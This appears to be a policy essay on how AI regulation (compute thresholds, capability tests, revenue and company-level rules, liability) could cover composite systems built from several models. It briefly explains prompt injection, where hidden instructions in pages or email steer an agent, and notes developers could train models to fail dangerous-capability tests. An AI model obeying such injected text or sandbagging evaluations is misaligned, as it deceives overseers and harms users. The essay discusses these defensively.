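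BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. It said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The control on weights was therefore never tested in practice. Some of the framework's wording may remain in the regulations, because the worldwide scope in the August 2026 text seems to date from it.

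### How far does the comparison go?

The table treats a model above a regulatory threshold as the equivalent of a controlled part.

| Technique | What would it do for System A? | What would it do for System C? |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis share | Nothing, since the controlled share is zero | Make coverage depend on the model's price |
| See-through rule | Nothing, since there is no controlled part inside | Keep the model regulated inside the product |
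| "Specially designed" | Nothing, since the router serves no controlled model | Possibly cover a scaffold made for that model |
| Direct product rule | Cover models distilled from a regulated one | Add little, since the model is already regulated |
| Collective capacity | Cover the whole, if the parts can be added up | Cover the whole |

Only collective capacity deals with System A as a combination, and it depends on a sensible way to add up the parts. Officials could add up computers' operations per second, although a cluster rarely achieved the full sum. Adding the training compute of four models is just as easy, but the total is a much weaker guide to what the models can do together, because their failures may overlap.

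Open model weights also differ from hardware because anyone can copy them perfectly at almost no cost. A cluster builder had to buy every machine, and each purchase left invoices and shipping records. The supercomputer rule works partly because the parts are physical and fill a building, whereas four models and a router can run on rented servers in several countries.

In another way, AI regulators have an easier task than export officials did. Export control tries to keep a capability out of a country, so it fails once a foreign buyer has the parts. The EU's model duties mostly require a company to test and document what it sells. Regulators can find a company that sells System A in Europe, and could make that company assess the combination if the law required it. They would have much more trouble with someone who downloads four open models and runs the router privately, just as export officials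 had trouble with people who built clusters from office computers.

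## Would capability-based triggers catch what compute triggers miss?

A capability trigger would catch System A only if somebody tested the router and its four models together. Testing each model separately would miss the combined system, as counting each model's training compute does, and as export officials missed clusters when they limited only single computers. Nobody could test every combination, so a regulator would have to choose which to test and accept that it will miss some.

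### Why regulators count training compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives the fullest defence of compute triggers. Training compute rises with capability, and developers of the most advanced models can't easily cut it without making the model worse. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and regulators could check it afterwards, for instance against the chip-hours that cloud companies bill. Training compute is also so expensive that a high threshold spares small companies, academics and individuals.

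Timing matters most in choosing between capability and compute triggers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but that governments often learn of them only after training or even release. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the main training run, a point too early for any capability test to work.

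*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) summarises a similar case that Heim and Koessler made in 2024. Heim and Koessler called compute thresholds a practical way to pick out models for closer examination, but conceded that the thresholds would become less useful if more compute stopped producing better models. Pistillo and colleagues also treat compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests.

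External checking is weaker in practice than in theory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### What the count leaves out

Training compute describes how one developer made one model, not how an integrator later assembles a system. In a footnote, Pistillo and colleagues cite earlier warnings that developers might keep several models below a threshold and combine the outputs. They mention two possible remedies, monitoring compute use below the threshold and adding other criteria, such as benchmark scores. Monitoring might expose a company that splits one large training run into four, but it would not flag System A, whose four unrelated developers each trained one ordinary model.

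*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute as the only trigger, because different kinds of model need very different amounts of it, more efficient training methods make any fixed threshold out of date, and developers are shifting computation from training to run time. The report still finds that training compute may be the best of the cost-based measures.

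Meyers and colleagues, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, object to the compute threshold on principle, because EU law is supposed to be technologically neutral and so should not favour one technical design over another without a good reason. Systems A and B show the problem, since the same four models escape the EU's presumption behind a router but meet it when merged. Meyers and colleagues list combinations of small specialised models among the techniques that weaken compute as a proxy. They add that companies and officials will focus on whether a model meets the threshold, when they should focus on whether it is dangerous.

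As a neutral alternative they suggest the number of users, which is easier to measure and harder to manipulate. It would treat A and B alike. But it would miss a team of five people who use System A to look for software flaws, because the damage from a cyberattack doesn't depend on how many people use the attacker's tools. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, though the paper says they bear no responsibility for it.)

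### How would a capability trigger work?

The most detailed proposal for the EU comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it as outside experts, so it is not the European Commission's position. Anyone designing such a trigger has to make five choices, and theirs are as follows:

1. **The unit tested** is a single general-purpose model.
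2. **The tasks** are four benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, plus parts of two benchmarks for agents.
3. **The scaffold** for the agent tasks has tools for running commands, running Python and editing code. It needn't be the best available, because the aim is only to rank models.
4. **The inference budget** is one run on the knowledge benchmark and the average of three on the other three non-agent benchmarks. With an average, a question that the model gets right in one run out of three earns a third of a point, while a best-of-three rule would give it full credit.
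5. **The passing score** is that of a reference model on the borderline, which the regulator would choose. They use GPT-4o as an illustration.

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the first four benchmarks into one number. They get the weights from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best captures how a set of models differ. Their data on more than 30 models gave these weights:

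| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To get a model's combined score, the regulator writes each result as a fraction of 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

GPT-4o scores 0.99, so a model with that score or higher would count as having high-impact capabilities. To save money, a developer could stop testing early if its model did badly on the first tests, for example scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro. As a rough limit, no benchmark should cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days.

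The regulator would update the benchmarks and the passing score every six months. These updates would be necessary because GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. But the passing score may change before a developer finishes a long project.

Pistillo and colleagues raise harder objections. It is much more difficult to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. Small changes in prompts alter test results, and a developer could train its model to fail the tests that matter. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator keep some of them hidden. They also expect developers to avoid low scores, which make a product look bad, but this would deter cheating only if the scores were public.

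A model that scores high on examinations is also not necessarily dangerous. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, therefore proposes two triggers in sequence. Models that pass a general capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk fields, would then undergo more expensive safety tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

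### Which combinations should regulators test?

Suppose each of the four models in System A gets the results in the first row below, and they do slightly better when an integrator combines them. All the benchmark results are invented.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 70% | 45% | 50% | 85% | 0.87 |
| The four together | 74% | 50% | 58% | 88% | 1.39 |

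All four models fall below 0.99, and the combination is well above it. A regulator that tested only individual models would clear all four, and under the two-step proposal none would reach the safety tests unless its developer intended it for a high-risk field. Real routers often gain less than this, as the earlier comparisons showed, but a regulator would have to test each combination to find out which ones do.

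*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids the problem in its definition, which covers "models and systems" that are no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. The difficulty is then the number of possible systems. Thirty models can form

(30 × 29 × 28) ÷ 6 = 4,060

groups of three, and 27,405 groups of four. With three scaffolds and four inference budgets, the groups of three alone need 48,720 tests. At $1,000 each, that is about $49 million for one benchmark, and every new model adds at least 435 more groups.

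A regulator could narrow down the groups without running most of them. If it has recorded how each of the 30 models answered the same questions, it can calculate how well every group would have scored with a vote or a perfect router. That takes 30 sets of test runs and a short program. It could then test the few dozen most promising groups in full, with tools. The shortcut fails for systems that write new answers from several drafts, and for long tasks in which one model's action changes the next model's input. So it would work least well for agents, which are probably the systems a regulator worries about most.

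Another option is to test only systems that companies actually put on the market. The parts and settings are then known, and there is a company to do the testing. The earlier illustration had 10,000 integrators paying €50,000 each, or €500 million in total. If each first ran a €1,000 screening test and 1% had to go further, the total would fall to €15 million:

10,000 × €1,000 + 100 × €50,000 = €15 million

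The saving depends on a screening test that rarely misses a dangerous system, and no such test seems to exist yet. Integrators would also have to repeat the test when they replaced a model. A criminal group that downloads four open-weight models and connects them privately would never run the test.

Regulators could also use incidents as the trigger, requiring the integrator to report any incident or near miss and test the system. This would produce few false alarms, and regulators wouldn't have to guess which combinations matter. Current EU law does only a little of this. The Act's rules on serious incidents don't cover System A unless it is high-risk, but Meyers and colleagues point out that general product rules still require a provider to report a system if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. System A's integrator might therefore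 have to report a danger it discovered. An incident trigger is useful for harms that begin small and recur, but it comes too late to prevent a single catastrophic one.

### Should inference compute count?

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the EU and the United States consider inference compute when they calculate whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's rule, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging approach, and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

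The first problem is deciding which compute to add up. Suppose a chat service uses one of System A's models, with 49 billion active parameters, to write a billion answers a day of 1,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, it uses about 10^23 FLOP a day and passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over 100 days. If someone had the same model make 10,000 attempts, of 10,000 tokens each, to break into one computer network, that would take about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold. A rule based on total compute over time would therefore catch the chat service and miss the attacker, because the total reflects how much a model is used.

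Counting per task makes more sense, but an agent that works for weeks may have no clear boundary between tasks, and a user can spread attempts over several accounts. A regulator could instead convert run-time computation into training compute. At the rates described earlier, using 1,000 times the normal amount might count as multiplying the training compute by 100. A System A model used this way would count as 4 × 10^26 FLOP, above every current threshold. But a small model trained with 10^23 FLOP would count as 10^25, so it would be classified as a systemic-risk model even if the user were a student sampling it 1,000 times per question.

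It is also unclear who could do the counting. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers and keep records, much as banks do. That is fairly easy for training, which involves a few large customers, and harder for millions of small automated requests. In System A, the company that hosts each model would see only the requests sent to that model, and only the integrator would see the whole task. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs. Cloud records also don't cover models that people run on their own machines.

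Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that 15 use technology that companies already sell. Ansari assumes in these ratings that the company cooperates and that users have modest ability, and none of the 20 would be adequate against a state. Pistillo and colleagues list inference thresholds as a question for further research.

### Should regulators add up the training compute of all the parts?

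This would be the simplest change. It would catch System A, which totals 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, in the EU but not in the three US states, where the threshold is higher.

Adding up the training compute of a product's models would catch too many other products. Any product that calls a frontier model exceeds the threshold before the integrator adds anything, so even a recipe app that uses one would count as a systemic-risk system. Products built from smaller models would often qualify too. The insurance app from the first section might use one model to read claims, a second to translate them and a third to draft replies. If each took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25. A service that lets customers choose among a hundred models would have a very large total even if each request went to only one of them.

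The sum is also a poor guide to what the parts can do together. Adding a fifth model that always makes the same mistakes as the other four raises the total by a quarter without improving the results. Running one model a thousand times may improve the results a lot but adds no training compute. System D could also stay below the limit, since a general model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the larger Evo 2 model, at about 2.2 × 10^24, add up to 6.2 × 10^24.

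In practice, an integrator that rents its models may also not know how much compute went into them, since developers don't always publish the figure.

### The four triggers compared

The first table uses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the two compute triggers. Its entries for the two capability triggers depend on the assumption that System A as a whole passes a capability threshold that none of its models passes alone.

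| Trigger | System A (router) | System B (merged) | System C (scaffold on a frontier model) | System D (general model with scientific tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model | Missed | Caught | Model caught, scaffold missed | Missed |
| Summed training compute | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed unless the parts are large |
| Capability of each model | Missed | Depends on the merged model's score | Model caught, extra capability from the scaffold may be missed | Probably missed |
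| Capability of the assembled system | Caught | Depends on the merged model's score | Caught | Caught only if the tests cover its specialism |

| Trigger | Typical false alarm | When it can apply | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model | A merged model that gained little from merging | Before training | Low |
| Summed training compute | An ordinary product that calls several large models | When the integrator chooses the parts | Low to calculate, high once the duties reach ordinary products |
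| Capability of each model | A model that does well in examinations but poses little danger | After training | Moderate, with new tests every six months |
| Capability of the assembled system | A strong general assistant with no dangerous skills | After assembly, and again when the parts change | High without a cheap screening test |

Only a test of the assembled system can catch A and D for the right reason, their capabilities. But it is the slowest and most expensive trigger, and it can't replace an early warning about a large training run. It therefore makes sense to keep the compute threshold for models and add a test for assembled products.

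*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no scientific agreement on compute thresholds and suggests studying hybrids that use both compute and test results. One version would require a screening test only for products whose parts total more than 10^25 FLOP. This would cover System A and exempt products built from very small models, but it would also exempt the version of System D at 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Specialist systems therefore need a separate trigger. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that some systems may be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores, and suggests additional thresholds for particular kinds of risk.

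### Has any government adopted a capability trigger?

The text of the EU AI Act includes a capability-based trigger. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note, points out that this wording could defeat attempts to use distillation to stay below the compute threshold. He finds it unclear how compute rules would treat several open models working together.

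The Joint Research Centre (2025) released six expert studies that October to inform the Act's implementation, including the one on the benchmark score described above. Another, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. As of December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have adopted an official set of benchmarks or a passing score. Even if it had, the score would not apply to System A as a whole, because Article 51 covers models.

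The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on compute and revenue and include no capability test. California considered one in May 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a draft of SB 1047 that would have covered models expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators removed this test before the final vote. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he wrote that a key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks. The law he signed a year later kept the compute threshold.

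Capability thresholds are more common in companies' own policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Each company's framework covers its own models, so none of the frameworks requires anyone to test a system that an integrator builds from several models by other developers.

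## Who should carry the obligations for a composite system?

The integrator is usually the best company to make responsible for a composite system, because it chooses the parts and may be the only company that sees them work together. But it needs information from the makers of the models, and its customers decide what the system is for. Rules that apply to a large company as a whole would help with laboratories that combine their own models. None of these arrangements does much about a person who downloads the parts and connects them privately.

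| Who is responsible | Trigger | Main duties | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Releasing a model above a compute or capability threshold | Test the model, build in safeguards, document its limits | How customers equip and combine the model |
| Integrator | Offering a system that a screening test flags | Test the whole, limit its permissions, keep logs, report incidents | Each model's test results, known failures and updates |
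| Large company | Spending or revenue above a set amount | Manage and disclose risks across all its models and systems | Mostly its own records |
| Deployer | Putting the system to a particular use | Check that it suits the use, supervise it, pay for harm | What the system can do and where it fails |

### Model developers

A developer can fix a fault once for every product that uses its model. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that this is cheaper and more effective than leaving each downstream company to deal with the same risk. The developer also knows how it trained the model and, unlike an integrator that rents access, can change the weights.

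A developer that rents out access to a model can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who argue that the technical links between AI agents and their developers may already restrain the agents more strongly than the law restrains human agents. They therefore expect computer science to help more than new rules modelled on human agents. But a developer loses much of this control once users can download the model's weights.

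Developers also can't foresee every combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous, non-public biological data, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data. Together they could create a serious risk that neither creates alone. That company could at least test its models together, but the four developers in System A may not even know that an integrator has combined theirs.

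But a developer can test its model with strong tools and a good scaffold without predicting every product. It can then publish what it tested and what it left out. That would cover much of the risk in System C, where one frontier model performs most of the task. It would help less with System A, because each developer would have to guess which of its competitors' models an integrator might choose.

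### Integrators and the orchestration layer

Hacker and Holweg list eight functions of the orchestration layer, which coordinates the models. These include dividing a job into steps, choosing an agent for each step, passing information between agents, resolving conflicts between them and pausing for human approval. The design of these functions affects the risk even if the models stay the same. A version of System A that needs a person's approval before it changes a company's network is safer than one that makes the change immediately, and only the integrator can decide which version to build.

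Hacker and Holweg use a coding agent to show how the EU's AI Act could miss an assembled system. The agent writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets around the world, so one mistake could do a lot of damage. Neither of the Act's high-risk lists covers this use, and an integrator could build such an agent from models below the systemic-risk threshold. In that case, nobody would have to assess the agent for severe risks.

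To close this gap, they sketch an "Article 25 for agents". A company that assembles a general-purpose agent for others to build on would become the provider of a "GPAI agent". It would have duties similar to those of model makers, adapted to risks such as unsafe tool use, too much autonomy, and errors that spread through a long series of actions.

They then argue against creating a separate category for agents now. They write that most of the risk comes from the underlying model and that the rules for models already cover it. They add that a new category would burden small firms, and that the EU's cybersecurity and product liability laws deal with some of the harm. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform and that agents that would need their own category are still mostly theoretical.

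Their argument about the underlying model works for System C, whose maker has to assess severe risks, but not for System A, because none of the four makers has that duty. Hacker and Holweg recognise the problem of models below the threshold. They suggest that a company whose scaffold adds significant risk might count as the provider of a new model, but concede that this will remain unclear until the EU's highest court rules on it. They also expect the case for a new category to grow stronger as agents combine more models.

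Hacker and Holweg make three narrower proposals for the Act:

- Companies that use autonomous agents in high-risk work should review them at set minimum intervals and keep records of the reviews.
- A company that puts a general agent to a regulated use, such as medical diagnosis, should become its provider even if product law looks only at the original maker's intentions.
- Model makers should have to give that company the information it needs to comply.

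All three concern high-risk uses, which System A's integrator could exclude.

An integrator may lack the access and expertise to test for severe risks. If it rents four models, it can't inspect their weights or training data, and a small firm is unlikely to employ specialists in biological weapons. But it can test what the assembled system does, or hire an outside evaluator. It also controls the system's permissions, logs and spending limits, and a law could start with obligations covering those.

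Prompt injection shows why permissions matter. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* points out that the attacks the Act tells system providers to guard against are older kinds, such as data poisoning, and mentions a prompt injection incident on Google's Antigravity platform. Better training may make a model less likely to obey hidden instructions, but the integrator decides whether an agent that reads incoming email can also make payments.

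### Large companies as a whole

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of its individual models. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing or training general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration.

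They argue that training compute per model is becoming a worse guide to risk, because capability also comes from scaffolding and run-time compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They question whether a system of dozens or hundreds of such models is safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

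A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage an AI company's safety systems. Neither risk comes from a model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which US law regulates partly as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, normally stay the same after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

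Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. A laboratory could report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its models or systems, whether they came from training, merging or a better scaffold. It would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, since the law would apply whether or not it found any. The duties could range from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants, with a chief risk officer and independent audits in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among these.

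A company might try to escape the obligations by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Few companies are large enough to need to do this, so it would be easy to notice.

Smaller companies are a harder problem. An integrator that downloads four open-weight models and pays ten engineers $200,000 each to connect them would spend $2 million a year on wages, a five-hundredth of the trigger. Even one that spent $5 billion assembling other companies' models might fall outside the sample wording, which counts only work intended to develop or train models. The proposal therefore covers scaffolding mainly at companies that also train models. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, but they concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for systems behind the frontier.

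### Should revenue decide who is covered?

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) prefer thresholds based on revenue to those based on training cost or compute. They write for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which would benefit from rules that exempt the start-ups it backs.

Their best argument concerns products with several makers. An image generator may combine one company's image-understanding model with another company's image-generating model, and a chat product may use a judge to choose among answers from several developers' models. A law that counted training costs would have to specify whether to add the models' costs together.

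DeepSeek made a 70-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the reasoning of its own larger model. By one estimate, the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the research and development behind the model cost close to $1 billion. The model's measured cost could therefore differ by a factor of a million depending on which spending the law counted. Revenue is easier to measure, and a company with a lot of it can afford to comply.

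Dividing up costs is a real problem, whatever the firm's interests. But revenue indicates whether a company can pay for safety work, not whether its system is dangerous. A free version or a private copy of System A would earn nothing. The choice of figure also matters. Appenzeller and Perault consider a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado too low and suggest that lawmakers might borrow the $550 billion cutoff from a congressional bill on online platforms. As a revenue threshold, that figure would exempt every company whose main business is AI models.

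Revenue is more useful for deciding how much a company must do. A small integrator could run a cheap screening test and publish the result, while a large one would pay for outside evaluators. If the screening test found a serious danger, the small integrator would need a full assessment too.

### Deployers

The deployer knows what the system is for. The same general assistant might summarise meetings at a company and help choose treatments at a hospital, and the hospital knows which mistakes could hurt a patient. The hospital can also require a doctor to approve each recommendation, and it can stop using the system if results get worse.

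Holding the deployer liable also spares a victim from working out which model failed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Hacker and Holweg discuss, a chatbot on the airline's website misled a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable and rejected its attempt to treat the chatbot as a separate agent. A company that deploys System A should not escape liability by blaming the router or one of the four models.

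Hacker and Holweg would write this principle into EU contract law. An agent's agreements would normally bind the company that deployed it, unless the other side knew or should have known that the agent had exceeded its authority. They would also bar agents from some transactions, or require extra safeguards for them, such as sales of a company's core assets or commitments above about €1 million. Such limits apply to what an agent does, however many models it contains.

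Rules on how AI is used can apply much more widely than lawmakers intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring. By their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Deployers are also badly placed to discover a hidden capability or a tendency to deceive. Lawmakers could address both problems by limiting deployers' duties to serious, clearly listed uses and to matters that deployers control.

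Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. A company with $2 million in assets that causes $1 billion of damage can pay only 0.2% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to be careful than the size of the harm would justify.

### How the companies could share the work

The companies need to exchange information, but one of them should still have the final responsibility. For System A, an arrangement led by the integrator could work as follows:

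1. Each model's maker documents the version, the tests it ran, the tools it used in them and the failures it found. Makers of open-weight models publish this information, since they don't know who will download them.
2. Contracts with makers that rent out access require notice before a model changes and allow the integrator to test the new version first.
3. The integrator tests the whole workflow with its real tools and permissions, and repeats the tests when a part changes.
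4. The deployer is told what the system can't do safely and agrees to report problems.
5. After an incident, the integrator files one joint report. Its logs show which model took each step, the makers explain their models' behaviour, and the deployer describes the harm.

Testing the whole workflow matters because parts that pass their own checks can still produce a bad result together. For example, a company might let one agent read customer files and another send email outside the company. Neither agent has permission to send the files out, but if the first shares their contents with the second, the second may email them anyway.

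De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, apply this idea to bank lending. In their model, a lender estimates how creditworthy an applicant is and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

Suppose two applicants are equally creditworthy and both have an estimate of 0.60. One has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 0.10, while the other has little history and an uncertainty of 0.30. With caution set at 0.5, their scores are 0.55 and 0.45. If the cutoff is 0.50, the bank lends only to the first.

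In one example, each component of a lending system passes a local check that people with the same score get the same decision. Yet people with short credit histories, who may belong disproportionately to a disadvantaged group, get fewer loans. The same disparity could arise with a single component, so the example shows that the check was too weak, not that combining components caused the harm.

One simulation linked 200 lending components through a shared signal about loan losses, and each component adjusted its caution in response. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component ever failed its local check. When a monitor tracked the overall gap and restricted the most cautious components, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

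These figures are not evidence about real banks. The published settings raise the components' caution slightly at each step, so much of the growth is built in. The monitor could also read the true gap directly, while a real bank might be able to measure it only with delays and errors. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe their work as a proposed design and a plan for testing it. All three work at Santander's AI laboratory, and they acknowledge that an institution has an incentive to find that its own design works.

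The design is still a useful checklist for an integrator or a large deployer. It includes a register of agents and their owners, a list of what each agent may do, and a map of the data, models and tools they share. The company monitors overall outcomes and can restrict or shut down agents when something goes wrong. A named person answers for each part of the process, so that no one can use shared responsibility as an excuse.

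### Systems A, C and D

| Case | Developers | Integrator | Rule for large companies | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sold by a small firm | Can document and test their own models | Can test the combination, so should lead | Misses the firm | Answers for its own use |
| C, sold by a small firm | Can test for most severe risks | Can test what its scaffold adds | Probably covers the model's maker, misses the firm | Answers for its own use |
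| D, sold to laboratories | Can restrict dangerous tools before release | Can test the general model with the tools | Misses a small integrator | Answers for laboratory safety |
| D, assembled by an anonymous user | Can act only before release | Is the user | Misses the user | Is the user |

The work is fairly easy to divide in System C. The model's maker tests for severe risks with a strong scaffold, and the integrator tests any unusual tools it adds. In System A, the integrator has to do more because nobody else has tested for severe risks. A company that builds System A for its own staff would also have obligations if the law covers internal use, which China's rules on generative AI services do not.

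The last row is different. Suppose an anonymous user downloads a general model, a biological model and free software to connect them, then runs everything on a private computer. This person is both integrator and deployer, earns no revenue and spends very little. A law could require a safety test, but someone planning an attack would ignore it. Prosecutors could act if police identified the user, but perhaps only after the harm had occurred.

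To reduce this risk, governments would have to limit the components or make harm harder to carry out.

Limits on components have to come before release. The developer of a dangerous biological model could leave hazardous data out of its training, or keep the weights private and check who uses the model. Neither step would recall copies that people already have. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models, but warn that these would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

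Limiting the means of harm doesn't require finding the system. A user who designs a dangerous organism on a computer still needs materials and equipment to make it, so suppliers could check DNA orders and customers. For cyberattacks, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models to strengthen its defences. A hospital that has fixed a flaw in its network is safe from attacks on that flaw, whether they come from one large model or several small ones.
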